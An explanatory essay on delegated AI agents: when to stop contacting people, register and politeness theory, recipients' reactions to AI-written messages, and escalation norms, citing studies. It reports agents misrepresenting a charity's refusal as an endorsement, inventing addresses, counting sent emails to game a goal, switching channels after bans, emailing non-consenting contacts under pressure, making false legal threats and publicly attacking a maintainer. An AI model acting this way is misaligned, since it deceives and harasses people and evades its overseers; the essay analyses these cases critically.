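Researchers have enough data on telephone sales to compute a stopping rule. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) examines 11,627 calls in which 79 salespeople at a European telecommunications firm offered its mobile customers a new electricity contract. Only 5.5 per cent of the calls ended in a sale, and the failed ones took up 82 per cent of the time.

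Their model is a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained further on these calls. At fixed moments during a call, it uses the transcript so far to decide whether to wait or quit. A sale counts as 1, and time spent waiting counts as a loss equal to the sales the seller could expect from spending that time on another call. The average call lasted 195 seconds, with an expected 0.055 sales per call, so waiting 30 more seconds loses 30/195 × 0.055, or about 0.0085 of a sale.

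The researchers trained the model without examples of salespeople quitting well. Because they knew how each recorded call had ended, they could work out afterwards that the seller should have quit each failed call at the first opportunity and stayed on each successful one to the end. The model learned to make those choices from the transcript alone. On 2,438 calls not used in training, a version that could quit after 60 or 90 seconds would have saved 46 of the 128 hours and lost 4 of the 132 sales. A version that could also quit after 30 seconds would have saved 69 hours. These results are calculated from recordings, not from live calls in which the firm's staff followed the model's advice.

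The salespeople tended to wait for an explicit no. The phrase that best predicted that they would give up was "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which customers rarely said early in a call, though they gave softer signs sooner. When the researchers used only the first minute to rank unseen calls by how likely they were to fail, none of the 60 per cent ranked most likely to fail ended in a sale. Staff had spent 55 hours on those calls. An agent can probably pick up similar signs in a builder's replies before he refuses outright.

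But the reward in this study measures only the benefit to the seller, not the time or patience of the person called, although Manzoor and colleagues mention that a firm could add customer satisfaction. The expected gain in sales comes from phoning more people. At 195 seconds a call, 46 hours is enough for about 850 extra calls, and at the same success rate about 800 of them would fail. Customers who don't want the contract get off the phone sooner, but several hundred more people get an unwanted call.

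The method would also restrain an email agent much less than a salesperson. A salesperson drops a hopeless call because they could use the time to call someone else. An agent can write to a thousand people at once, so pursuing one takes almost no time from the others, and the calculation has to explicitly include the burden on recipients.

### The AI Village emails

In one well-documented case, agents in AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, ignored this burden. Sage gives AI agents from several companies their own computers and email accounts and a shared group chat, sets them an open-ended goal, and publishes their activity on its website, AI Digest.

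In October 2025, a group of AI agents had the goal of reducing global poverty as much as possible. They built an online tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and on 28 October they emailed more than 50 organisations about it. By the next day they had received a few automatic replies promising an answer within five business days, and a polite refusal from the charity Heifer International. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), they then sent urgent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines, wrote to more than 20 further organisations and prepared four tiers of reminders. A day's silence from a charity means very little, some of these charities had said how long they would take, and the agents had set the deadline themselves.

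The agents treated an explicit refusal as an endorsement. Tekofsky recounts in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that two representatives of the charity Heifer had separately turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool, and passed this on to the other agents as "social proof". Later emails told other charities that Heifer found the tool valuable, and then that it had adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, and its notes contained both that rejection and the claim of social proof, but it still wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

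In November the agents promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts in the same way, and AI Digest counted more than 120 emails. Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails each, and Gemini's were accurate.

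The next goal to cause trouble came on 22 December, when Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, asked the agents for as many "random acts of kindness" as they could manage. An act would count only if they got confirmation that the person appreciated it. The agents chose to send thank-you emails and instead counted the ones they had sent, which was easier to verify. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that warns of possible inaccuracies, describes how carefully they checked that each email had gone out. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 emails and had one confirmed positive response.

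That day Claude Opus 4.5 thanked the well-known programmers Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, and Rob Pike, who helped create the Go language. Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the events from the project's published logs. The agent had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which reveals the author's email address even when their profile hides it. People who hide their address have already given some sign that they do not want mail from strangers.

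Pike published the email with a furious response that included "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Van Rossum replied "Stop." Another developer, Dan Abramov, told the agent to inform the whole village that spamming people was not a kindness, and to confirm that it had done so. His request applied to all the agents, as a standing request must when several agents share a goal.

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They began preparing contributions to open-source software, and 37 minutes later he also ruled out unsolicited code changes and comments. According to *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, a blog post by the agent Gemini 3.1 Pro, he restated the ban in 2026 and extended it to posting on websites. Both times he extended the ban, the agents had moved to a channel he had not mentioned in his previous instruction.

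Willison criticized Sage for letting agents send unsolicited email to real people without a human reviewing it. He considered factual errors in the emails a lesser problem, because everyone expects agents to make mistakes. He argued that a human should always make the decision to take up a stranger's time. He also objected to the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", because it led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

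Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not yet worked out how to handle it. The agents have email accounts because Sage wants to see how well they perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He conceded that the team should probably have changed the prompt when the agents started writing to charities. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but said people had reacted more negatively than the team had predicted. He also defended observing how agents pursue open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important", a line Hawking quotes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*.

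Binksmith is probably right that the emails took up little time, since anyone can delete a thank-you note in seconds. But they had almost no value to justify taking even that much. People value thanks because somebody meant them, and nobody at Sage had decided to thank Rob Pike. Even the first message fails the stopping rule.

Willison's principle is less restrictive than it sounds if it concerns who chose the recipient. The homeowner picked the builder on the architect's recommendation and wants to hire him, so an agent that writes to the builder is carrying out a human decision to make contact. The Village's agents, by contrast, drew up their own lists of strangers to contact.

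The case shows that agents can behave like this, but not how often they do. Tekofsky makes the same point in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* and adds that each model ran as a single copy with its own accumulated memory. Most of these models are also more than a year old.

### A manager who wants a bigger number

In an ordinary office, the pressure to contact more people is likely to come from the user. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested this with a fictional Hong Kong asset manager that had 38 staff and 415 contacts on file. An agent running on deepseek-chat had to email clients their quarterly results. In the main comparison, only 14 contacts met all the firm's conditions: they were current clients, qualified as professional investors, and had agreed to receive marketing.

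Whenever the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained again. The manager said that the number was lower than expected and that the partners were unhappy, and finally made a "last ask" for the best number the agent could get. None of the six messages gave permission to contact anyone outside the eligible group. In the most forceful one, the manager demanded "a serious number by end of day".

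The agent emailed ineligible people far more often when its instructions didn't state the three conditions. It did so in 13 of 15 runs when the instructions said only that it helps with client communications and reporting, and in 4 of 15 when they stated the conditions. (The abstract gives 2, which is the figure for a milder version with three complaints.) In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 131 (60 per cent) had no demonstrable record of consent. The paper puts the share without consent at 94 per cent, but this figure fits the share of recipients who were not among the 14 eligible people.

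In runs with the conditions stated, the model argued with the manager, writing in one that "the size of the database is not the relevant measure". Even so, under the six complaints, every run included at least one search that dropped a condition, whether or not the model then emailed the people it found. A manager who checked only the sent folder would have missed most of these searches.

Each complaint from the manager makes another email seem more worthwhile, while the burden on recipients seems unchanged because none of them is part of the conversation. Written conditions for stopping help because the manager's displeasure does not change them.

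In Hong Kong, a firm that uses personal data for direct marketing without consent commits an offence, with a maximum penalty of HK$500,000 and three years in prison. The opt-out rule in the US CAN-SPAM Act is looser, since it lets a business write first and requires it to stop only if the recipient opts out. Neither rule limits the number of reminders sent to people who have consented or have not opted out, so a sender can obey both and still annoy people.

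Voroshilov also tested technical controls. The agent contacted no ineligible people in 15 runs when the conditions were stated and it had a search tool that enforced them, a check before each email and a log. With only the check and the log, it tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt. The evidence comes from one invented firm and almost entirely from one model. Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, wrote the manager's messages and scored the results alone. The gap between 4 and 13 runs is large enough to take seriously, though the exact rates would differ in other settings.

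### What happens to a refusal inside the software

After a recipient says no, an agent needs a mechanism that keeps it from asking again. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects to see how AI companions, which act as a friend or partner, differ from assistants, which help with tasks. These systems mostly contact their own users, so the refusals come from users, but an agent acting on someone's behalf could use the same mechanisms to handle a refusal from someone else, such as a builder.

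The agents respond very differently when a user declines an offer. N.E.K.O, a companion that invites its user to play small games, waits longer before the next invitation. Leon, an assistant, uses a model to judge whether the user's reply was a refusal and, if so, makes similar suggestions less often. GAIA, another assistant, has a prompt that tells the model not to repeat declined offers, but no code enforces this. Miru, a companion, writes the user's reactions into its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that lets the user see that entry.

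Projects also differ in how they interpret silence. In Miru's prompt, a long absence may indicate coldness, and an unanswered message is a reason to send a light greeting. This gets the inference backwards, because under the stopping rule an unanswered message lowers the chance of a reply. Another companion project, dylan-heartbeat, wakes the model after a period without messages and sends whatever it writes to the user's phone, unless the model outputs a specific marker for taking no action. An unwanted message from that system may therefore be a result of it working as designed.

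Feng and colleagues read the software without running it, so they can't report how often the prompts fail. Their recommendations are still sensible. Developers should store refusals as fixed rules, and the software should send a message only if the model has actively decided to. For the builder, the software would store "flat out until March" as a date before which the email tool refuses to send him anything. "This job isn't for me" would block further requests about the extension, and "please stop contacting me" would block his email address, his phone number and direct messages to him in the group chat, for every agent the homeowner uses.

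Such a block would have stopped Sonnet 4.5 from writing to Heifer again, but not from misrepresenting the charity's answer to others. It also depends on a model classifying the reply correctly. A hesitant "maybe later" could be classified either way in Leon. Keeping the builder's exact words next to the rule would let the homeowner spot a mistake.

Restrictions in code aren't enough when an agent controls an entire computer. Willison at first thought that Sage should have disabled the agents' email accounts instead of changing their prompt. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere, so some instruction was necessary too.

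### Agents that give in too soon

A user needs an agent that doesn't back down at the first sign of resistance. If the other party says "Tuesday's no good," the agent should be able to propose Wednesday. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* measures how well agents hold out for their users in two settings, arranging a meeting and buying a product. The other party, always an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, makes the first proposal, and the two have up to ten rounds to agree.

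In the meeting tasks, the agent knows how much its user likes each time slot, and the other party has exactly opposite preferences. At least three slots are free for both. A score of 1 means the agent got the best of these slots for its user, and 0 means the other party got its own favourite. For purchases, the score likewise depends on where the price falls between the lowest the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay.

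The four models tested (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) completed nearly all the tasks, but their average score was below the midpoint for meetings and close to zero for purchases. In one case GPT-4.1 first proposed its user's favourite slot but soon gave it up. In another it accepted the first slot it was offered, although the user already had a meeting then.

Some of this was lack of effort. In 95 per cent of purchases, GPT-4.1 neither gathered the relevant information nor bargained properly. The other three models usually did both but still got a poor price in about 90 per cent of their purchases, so following the steps of negotiation was not enough. Explicit instructions to seek the best outcome for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases, but barely changed GPT-4.1's. All four models now have successors.

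Agents pester charities that do not answer and give in to people who do. One possible explanation, which none of these studies tested, is that models tend to accommodate whoever is talking to them. That would include a seller who names a price or a manager who wants a bigger number, but not a charity that hasn't replied.

This benchmark's scoring gives no weight to the relationship, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent has good judgement about when to stop. An agent that negotiated a builder down to the lowest price he would accept would score 1, but the homeowner would then have a resentful builder working in the kitchen for three months. Microsoft acknowledges this problem, noting that pushing too hard over a meeting with a senior executive may damage a valuable relationship. Developers who trained agents on this score alone would teach them to count the benefits of persistence and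 ignore the harm it does, which is the mistake the Village's agents made.

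## Matching tone and formality to the recipient

An agent reminding the builder, Tom Harris, about his quote could write "Tom, any joy with the quote?" or "Dear Mr Harris, I write further to my email of 3 March". The two messages make the same request, but at most one suits his relationship with the homeowner.

### Register, politeness and warmth

People often confuse register, meaning how formal a message is and what style it uses, with politeness, and so do specialists. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, notes that linguists have variously described politeness as formality, deference, indirectness, etiquette and tact. Here, politeness means the effort to avoid offending or imposing on the recipient, and warmth means the care for them that a message expresses. A message can have any of these without the others:

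| Message | Register | Polite | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi Tom, hope the roof job's going well. Any joy with the quote? No rush." | Informal | Yes | Yes |
| "Tom. Quote?" | Informal | No | No |
| "Dear Mr Harris, I would be grateful for your quotation when convenient." | Formal | Yes | No |
| "Dear Mr Harris, I note that you have again failed to send a quotation." | Formal | No | No |
| "Dear Mr Harris, We were so sorry to hear about your father. Please do not give the quotation a thought." | Formal | Yes | Yes |

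*Universals in language usage* (Brown and Levinson, 1978) sets out the standard theory of politeness, which covers both "polite friendliness and polite formality". An agent told only to "be polite" therefore still has to choose a register.

### Face and the weight of a request

The theory starts from the idea of face, which Brown and Levinson took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Face is the public self-image that a person claims. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A reminder threatens the builder's negative face because it presses him to do something. If it also suggests that he forgot, it threatens his positive face.

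A speaker can handle the threat in several ways. From the bluntest to the most cautious, the homeowner could:

- make the request outright ("Send me the quote")
- appeal to friendliness or common ground ("We love what you did next door and can't wait to see your ideas")
- apologise and leave a way out ("Sorry to chase, I know you're busy. Could you send it when you get a moment?")
- hint ("We're seeing the bank about the budget on Friday")
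- say nothing.

In the 1987 edition of the theory, *Politeness*, the choice depends on the weight of the request, *W*:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

A speaker should be more cautious in making a request when the social distance from the recipient (*D*) is greater, when the recipient has more power over the speaker (*P*), or when their culture treats the request as a bigger imposition (*R*).

Suppose the homeowner has to move a Thursday appointment to the following week. The table scores the request for three recipients, using an invented scale from 1 to 5 for each term:

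| Recipient | *D* | *P* | *R* | *W* | Suitable request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend (lunch) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | "Can we do lunch next week instead?" |
| Builder (site visit) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | "Hi Tom, sorry to mess you about. Could we move Thursday's visit to next week?" |
| Judge (court hearing) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | A formal application to the court, with reasons |

The same request to reschedule is a bigger imposition when it concerns a hearing, because moving a hearing also disrupts the court and the other side. Many courts don't allow one party to write privately to the judge about a case, so the agent should not email the judge, however respectful the message.

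An agent should keep the three scores separate, because the total alone is not enough to choose a register. Asking the close friend for a large loan might score 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, the same as asking the builder to move his visit. The friend should get a long explanation and an easy way to refuse, but addressing her like a tradesman the homeowner has met once would be odd. Distance and power mostly determine how formal to be, and the size of the imposition mostly determines how much to apologise and explain.

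The most common objection to the theory, according to Lim's *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, is that it does not hold in every culture. Critics say it generalises a Western picture of an individual who guards their own freedom of action. Elsewhere, people may think of themselves first as members of a group, and being polite may mean using the form the setting requires, without weighing any threat to anyone's face. Japanese speakers, for example, use honorifics even when nobody's face is at risk.

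Defenders reply that the theory claims only that everyone wants approval and freedom from interference, and that cultures differ in how much they value each and how they protect it. Brown and Levinson based their model on three unrelated languages: English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Dimitrova-Galaczi argues that much of the dispute comes from confusing the everyday idea of politeness, which varies between societies, with the technical concept.

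This reply saves the theory but makes it less useful for prediction. If each culture sets its own values for *D*, *P* and *R*, an agent can use the formula to work out what to find out about a recipient, but not to find the answers. Research has also moved away from fixed formulas. Penelope Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes a shift towards studying how people negotiate politeness as they interact.

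### Whose distance and whose power

When an agent writes the message, distance and power still describe the user's relationship with the recipient. The agent has no relationship with any of these people. If it treated everyone as a stranger and scored *D* as 5, the weight of moving lunch with the close friend would rise from 3 to 7, and she would get a message suited to the builder. She would probably ask what was wrong, as the families did in Garfinkel's boarder exercise.

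Earlier messages are the best evidence of how close two people are, since they show how the two greet each other, whether they use first names and how much they bother to explain. But messages don't record everything that happens between them. A homeowner who wrote "Dear Mr Harris" to a builder may since have spent an hour chatting with him on site.

Power is harder to infer because it can change without anyone mentioning it. While the homeowner is collecting quotes, the builder wants the job and has little power over them. Once he has knocked out the kitchen wall, the homeowner depends on him to come back and finish. If *P* rises from 2 to 4, the weight of moving a visit rises from 7 to 9, and the agent should apologise more. The agent therefore needs to know what stage the building work has reached.

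The agent could ask the user one question about each new contact, such as "How well do you know her?", and store the answer. This would bother the user less than asking about the tone of every email. If the agent can't ask, it can reasonably be slightly formal with someone who appears only in a company directory, because strangers expect some formality, but that would be a bad choice for someone the user has exchanged hundreds of messages with.

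### How formality shifts within a thread

The right register can change between one message and the next. In another theory that Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews, the linguist Bruce Fraser treats politeness as keeping to the current terms of a "conversational contract", which the participants revise as they talk. In an email thread, they usually revise it without comment:

| Shift | Cue | If the agent restarts at its default register |
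|---|---|---|
| To first names | The builder signs off as "Tom", or uses the homeowner's first name | "Dear Mr Harris" reads as a snub, or as a sign that he has done something wrong |
| To shorter greetings and sign-offs | Replies arrive within minutes and lose their greetings | "I hope this email finds you well" appears in the sixth message of the afternoon |
| To a cooler tone | A promised date has passed without an explanation | A cheerful note suggests that the date never mattered |
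| Back to formal language | The message has serious consequences, such as turning down the quote or ending the contract | "Quick update! We've gone with someone else" makes light of his lost work |

The first two shifts reduce the distance between the homeowner and the builder, and the other two increase it again. The participants don't have equal rights to make these shifts. In many workplaces the senior person is the one who suggests first names, so an agent writing to a director should follow her lead.

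Formality carries meaning, so an accidental shift sends a message nobody intended. If the homeowner and Tom have been on first-name terms for a month and the agent's next email opens "Dear Mr Harris", Tom may reasonably expect to read that he has lost the job.

An agent can easily lose the tone of an existing correspondence, because the software may give the model only a summary such as "builder, quote overdue", which leaves out the first names and the jokes. Including the last few messages word for word would help, as would storing the current form of address with the contact's details. An agent that copies the user's style everywhere has the opposite problem, and may put jokes and emojis in a letter to a court.

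Cooling the tone requires more care than the other shifts because it expresses displeasure on the user's behalf. The homeowner may not be displeased, or may have decided to stay friendly until the roof is on. An agent can match a shorter greeting without asking, but it should check with the homeowner before expressing annoyance to the builder.

### Models' default tone

Models strongly default to a formal, caring register in email. *Email in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, March 2026) measured this with a game called HR Simulator. The player works in human resources at a fictional company and has to resolve five awkward situations by email. In one, a new engineer has asked for a private office, which only managers get, and the player has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o plays the recipients and then judges whether the email achieved its goal. In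 two scenarios, it also makes up what happened afterwards.

In an analysis of more than 600 emails, people succeeded in 23.5 per cent of their attempts, compared with 54 per cent for Kimi K2 and 48 per cent for Qwen 3. Three other models did about as well as people, at 22 to 28 per cent. Emails that people drafted and models rewrote often did better than those written by people or models alone. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each succeeded about 40 per cent of the time when writing from scratch and nearly always when rewriting a person's draft. The benefit of combining the two was smaller when other models judged the emails.

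These rates measure whether a simulated recipient gives in, not whether a real one would be content. Under the judge's instructions for the private office scenario, what the engineer actually thinks "should matter less" than whether the email convinces him. In another, an employee with a newborn has to return to the office, and his written agreement is enough for a pass. The judge may also favour writing like its own. Model-written emails are longer, but GPT-4o still mostly preferred them after the researchers controlled for length.

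The results on tone apply more directly to a delegated agent. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each email from 1 to 7 for formality (from casual to corporate) and for empathy (how far it tried to understand and help with the recipient's concern). Its scores agreed well with those of human raters. Most model emails scored high on both. Human emails varied more, and some players who had failed several times wrote curt, casual ones. When models rewrote human emails, they made them more formal and more empathetic.

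When the researchers asked for an email scoring 1 out of 7 on both scales, the models couldn't write one without examples to copy. Yet a builder on a roof needs a short message like "Can't do Thurs. Next week?", which would score low on both.

Human readers also notice a change of tone when a model helps with the writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, then edited a model's version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing how they had been written. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed friendlier (by 4.5 points), more optimistic (9.6), more confident (7.8) and less angry (3.7) in the AI-assisted versions. If the same happens in email, an agent asked to sound cooler after a missed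 deadline may still sound too pleasant.

The distortion averaged about 10 points when the model had only a numerical rating of the writer's opinion or a few bullet points, and about 5 when it rewrote a paragraph the writer had supplied. A delegated agent usually starts from a short instruction, which resembles the bullet points.

Asking users to approve each draft may not correct the tone. Writers changed the model's text only 23 per cent of the time, mostly in small ways. Warning another group about the distortions did not reliably change how often they edited.

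### When models judge the emails too

Nguyen and colleagues also compared how different models judge the same emails, and found that larger models prefer more tactful ones. The researchers defined tact separately for each scenario, based on an email's content rather than its tone. A tactful email gets its message across without raising matters that will cause trouble later.

In the private-office scenario, for instance, the player knows that the engineer's new salary is $200,000, up from $150,000 in his last job. Smaller models preferred emails that mentioned the raise to make him feel grateful and discourage further negotiation. Larger models disliked them, and the researchers considered the tactic passive-aggressive. Among the emails in this scenario on which small and large models disagreed strongly, those the larger models preferred averaged about 4.5 out of 7 for tact, and those the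 smaller models preferred averaged about 3.5. A general politeness score separated the two groups less well.

A large model assigned the tact scores, so some of this pattern may reflect preferences that large models share. The judges' preferences may also explain why rewriting helped so much. In the private-office scenario, the ten emails that GPT-4o favoured most as a judge scored between 3.17 and 3.83 for tact. Human emails averaged 3.04 and Claude's averaged 4.28, while human drafts rewritten by Claude averaged 3.89, close to that range.

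Larger models also agreed more with each other about which emails succeeded. Pairs of the most advanced models reached about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may be developing shared norms of communication that differ from human judgement. They want people to choose workplace norms deliberately rather than adopt the tendencies of whichever models they use.

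Agreement among models is not yet a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, since it involves no expectations among people. It could lead to one if companies used models to sort or score incoming email. Senders who wrote in the style the models favoured would get more answers, others would copy them, and eventually people would expect that style and find a plain message rude. The study observed none of these steps, and an agreement of 0.5 leaves plenty of room for the models' preferences to differ.

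A more immediate risk is that tone stops being informative. In Röttger and colleagues' study, readers' impressions of the AI-assisted writers varied significantly less on 22 of 29 measures. If every email the builder receives is formal and considerate, he can no longer tell from the tone when something has gone wrong.

### How recipients react to messages from an AI

People trust a work email much less if they believe that an AI wrote it without supervision. For *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. The researchers then told each participant that JT had written it alone, had used an AI tool to refine and present his thoughts, or had left the writing entirely to the tool, with no oversight. The average ratings for the email, out of 7, were:

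| Who wrote the email | Trust in JT | Reflects JT's real beliefs | Would use the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 | 5.55 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 5.39 | 5.46 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.12 | 4.23 |

The small difference in trust between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The last row corresponds to a delegated agent that sends emails without review. The email expressed an opinion, so the drop may be smaller for everyday requests. A reader has good reason to doubt that JT holds a view he never wrote down, but less reason to doubt that the homeowner wants to move Thursday's visit.

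Participants thought it important to disclose the use of AI (5.40 out of 7) and predicted that disclosure would hardly affect their view of a text. Yet those who learned that an AI had written the message trusted JT less. Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox, because people benefit from hiding what others want them to reveal. For work emails, this incentive mainly affects those who leave the writing to an AI, since admitting to some help barely reduced trust in JT. The loss of trust from disclosure is well established. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure lowered trust.

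The type of message matters as well. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 people in Japan rated the writers of various texts and were then told what share of each text an AI had supposedly written or edited. The larger the share, the more their ratings fell. For personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital, ratings of the writer's caring and likability fell by about half a point more per question, on a seven-point scale, than for factual texts. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after being told that an AI had contributed 10 per cent of it.

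*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which some people who use AI to write draw a similar line. They find the tools acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships. So messages to close friends are among the riskiest to delegate, even though the politeness formula gives them the lowest weight. A friend won't mind a blunt text about moving lunch that the homeowner wrote, but may be hurt to learn that an agent wrote a letter of sympathy, however well worded.

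Employees also hold managers to a stricter standard than they hold themselves to. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a survey of 1,100 professionals in which AI made managers' emails look more professional, but heavier use reduced trust in the managers. Euronews (2025) reports that 83 per cent of employees considered a supervisor sincere when the message used little AI help, compared with 40 per cent when it used a lot.

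Recipients can only penalise AI use if they know about it or suspect it, and often they don't. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), an experiment with 647 people, found that participants judged senders much more harshly when told that an AI had written the message. When the researchers didn't mention AI, participants' impressions were almost the same as for a message written by a human. Even reminding participants that the sender might have used AI did not make them properly sceptical.

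Colleagues may be harder to fool, since they see many messages from the same person. In a workplace survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 76 of roughly 990 respondents mentioned stock formatting and phrasing as signs that nobody had reviewed a message. That is a small share, though they raised the issue in their own words. To them, an agent's default register suggests that the sender didn't read the message before it went out.

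Most of these studies concern AI as a writing tool, but Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026) asked directly about delegated agents in *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*. They showed 2,617 users of a dating app mock-ups of an agent that would message matches on a user's behalf, and asked about both sending and receiving such messages. While 40.7 per cent were more willing to use an agent than to deal with someone else's, only 2.1 per cent were less willing. The respondents, most of whom answered in Russian, only said what they would do, and people care unusually much about who is writing to them when they are dating. But the same people answered for both roles, so the gap can't be explained by senders being keener on AI than recipients.

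## Escalating against the other party and escalating to the user

Suppose Tom Harris has promised the quote twice and missed both dates. The agent could email the architect to complain about him, or ask the homeowner what to do next. People call both escalation. The first is external, because it puts pressure on Tom, and the second is internal.

An agent can respond to the same obstacle by escalating against the other party or escalating to the user, and the shared word makes the two easy to confuse. A call-centre worker who escalates a complaint passes it to a supervisor in the same firm, whereas a customer who escalates a dispute makes it more serious. If the homeowner writes "Escalate if you've heard nothing by Friday", the agent could either ask the homeowner a question or threaten Tom.

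An agent that can't tell which kind of escalation the user meant should ask, because a needless threat does far more harm than a needless question. The homeowner can answer a question in a minute, but a threat may drive the builder away, and he will remember it even if the agent apologises.

### The usual steps

People who aren't getting what they asked for usually add pressure one step at a time:

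| Step | In the builder's case | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | "Just checking you got my email about the quote" | Nothing beyond the original request |
| Direct question | "Are you still able to quote for this job?" | Tom has to commit himself |
| Stated deadline | "We're choosing a builder on the 20th, so we'd need your quote by then" | He may lose the job |
| Copying in a superior | The architect receives the next email too | Someone whose opinion matters to him is watching |
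| Formal complaint | A letter to his trade association | A body that can penalise him gets involved |
| Publicity | A one-star review that names his firm | Strangers judge him, and the homeowner can't control what they do |

Tom has no boss, so the architect is the nearest equivalent. An agent that sends several reminders is still on the first step, because repeating a reminder adds no new kind of pressure.

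The tacit norm for moving up these steps is that the sender gives notice before adding pressure and leaves enough time to act on it. Tom can't meet a deadline of the 20th if he first hears of it on the 21st. The AI Village agents broke this norm when they sent charities "TODAY ONLY" deadlines a day after their first email.

People also expect the sender not to skip steps. Each step gives Tom an easy chance to put things right, and if the architect hears about the problem before Tom does, Tom may conclude that the homeowner wanted to embarrass him. But people accept that someone who sees loose scaffolding above a pavement should phone the council at once, and that an employee harassed by a colleague need not start by sending that colleague a polite reminder.

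The pressure should be proportionate to the wrong. Tom has no contract yet, so a complaint to his trade association about a late quote would be absurd, though it would be reasonable if he had taken a deposit and vanished. An agent can misjudge the wrong by counting how many messages it has sent, but even after six unanswered emails, Tom still owes the homeowner only one late quote.

A considerate sender also makes it easy for both sides to return to normal once the problem is fixed. If Tom sends the quote on the 19th, nobody needs to mention the delay again. Going public makes this harder, because a review stays online after the dispute is over.

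These norms describe common practice, but what counts as added pressure varies between groups. Contributors to the Linux kernel routinely copy the responsible maintainers and a public mailing list on their patches, so copying people in is not a threat there. In a small office, copying in the director can feel like an accusation.

### Legal threats over a delivery that had arrived

One of the earliest documented cases comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which language models ran a vending machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2 and ordered stock by emailing wholesalers. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies.

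In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic replaced long ago, checked its stock only once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, at first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, though the goods accounted for only $272.50. Near the end it threatened "total nuclear legal intervention".

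Nobody can act on one second's notice, and the demand was more than 100 times the value of the goods. The complaint was also false. A careful person would check the facts again before each escalation, and here rechecking the stock would have ended the dispute.

The model's task was to run the business, including emailing suppliers. No person read its messages. The only "user" was an automatic prompt to continue, sent whenever the model stopped using its tools.

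In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first tried to escalate internally and then escalated externally. It had failed to stock the machine because it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It searched for an "escalation path", tried to find a support team that did not exist, and wrote to an unnamed executive team for help. It then declared the business closed. When it kept being charged the $2 fee, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI.

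Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the best average result of any model, finishing with $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. A model that does well on average can therefore still have an occasional disastrous run. Five runs per model are too few to show how common such runs are.

### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent went almost directly from having its code rejected to publicly criticizing the person who rejected it. The account crabby-rathbun had submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it because the project did not accept code from AI agents. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him by name of prejudice and gatekeeping. 404 Media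 quotes its complaint that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

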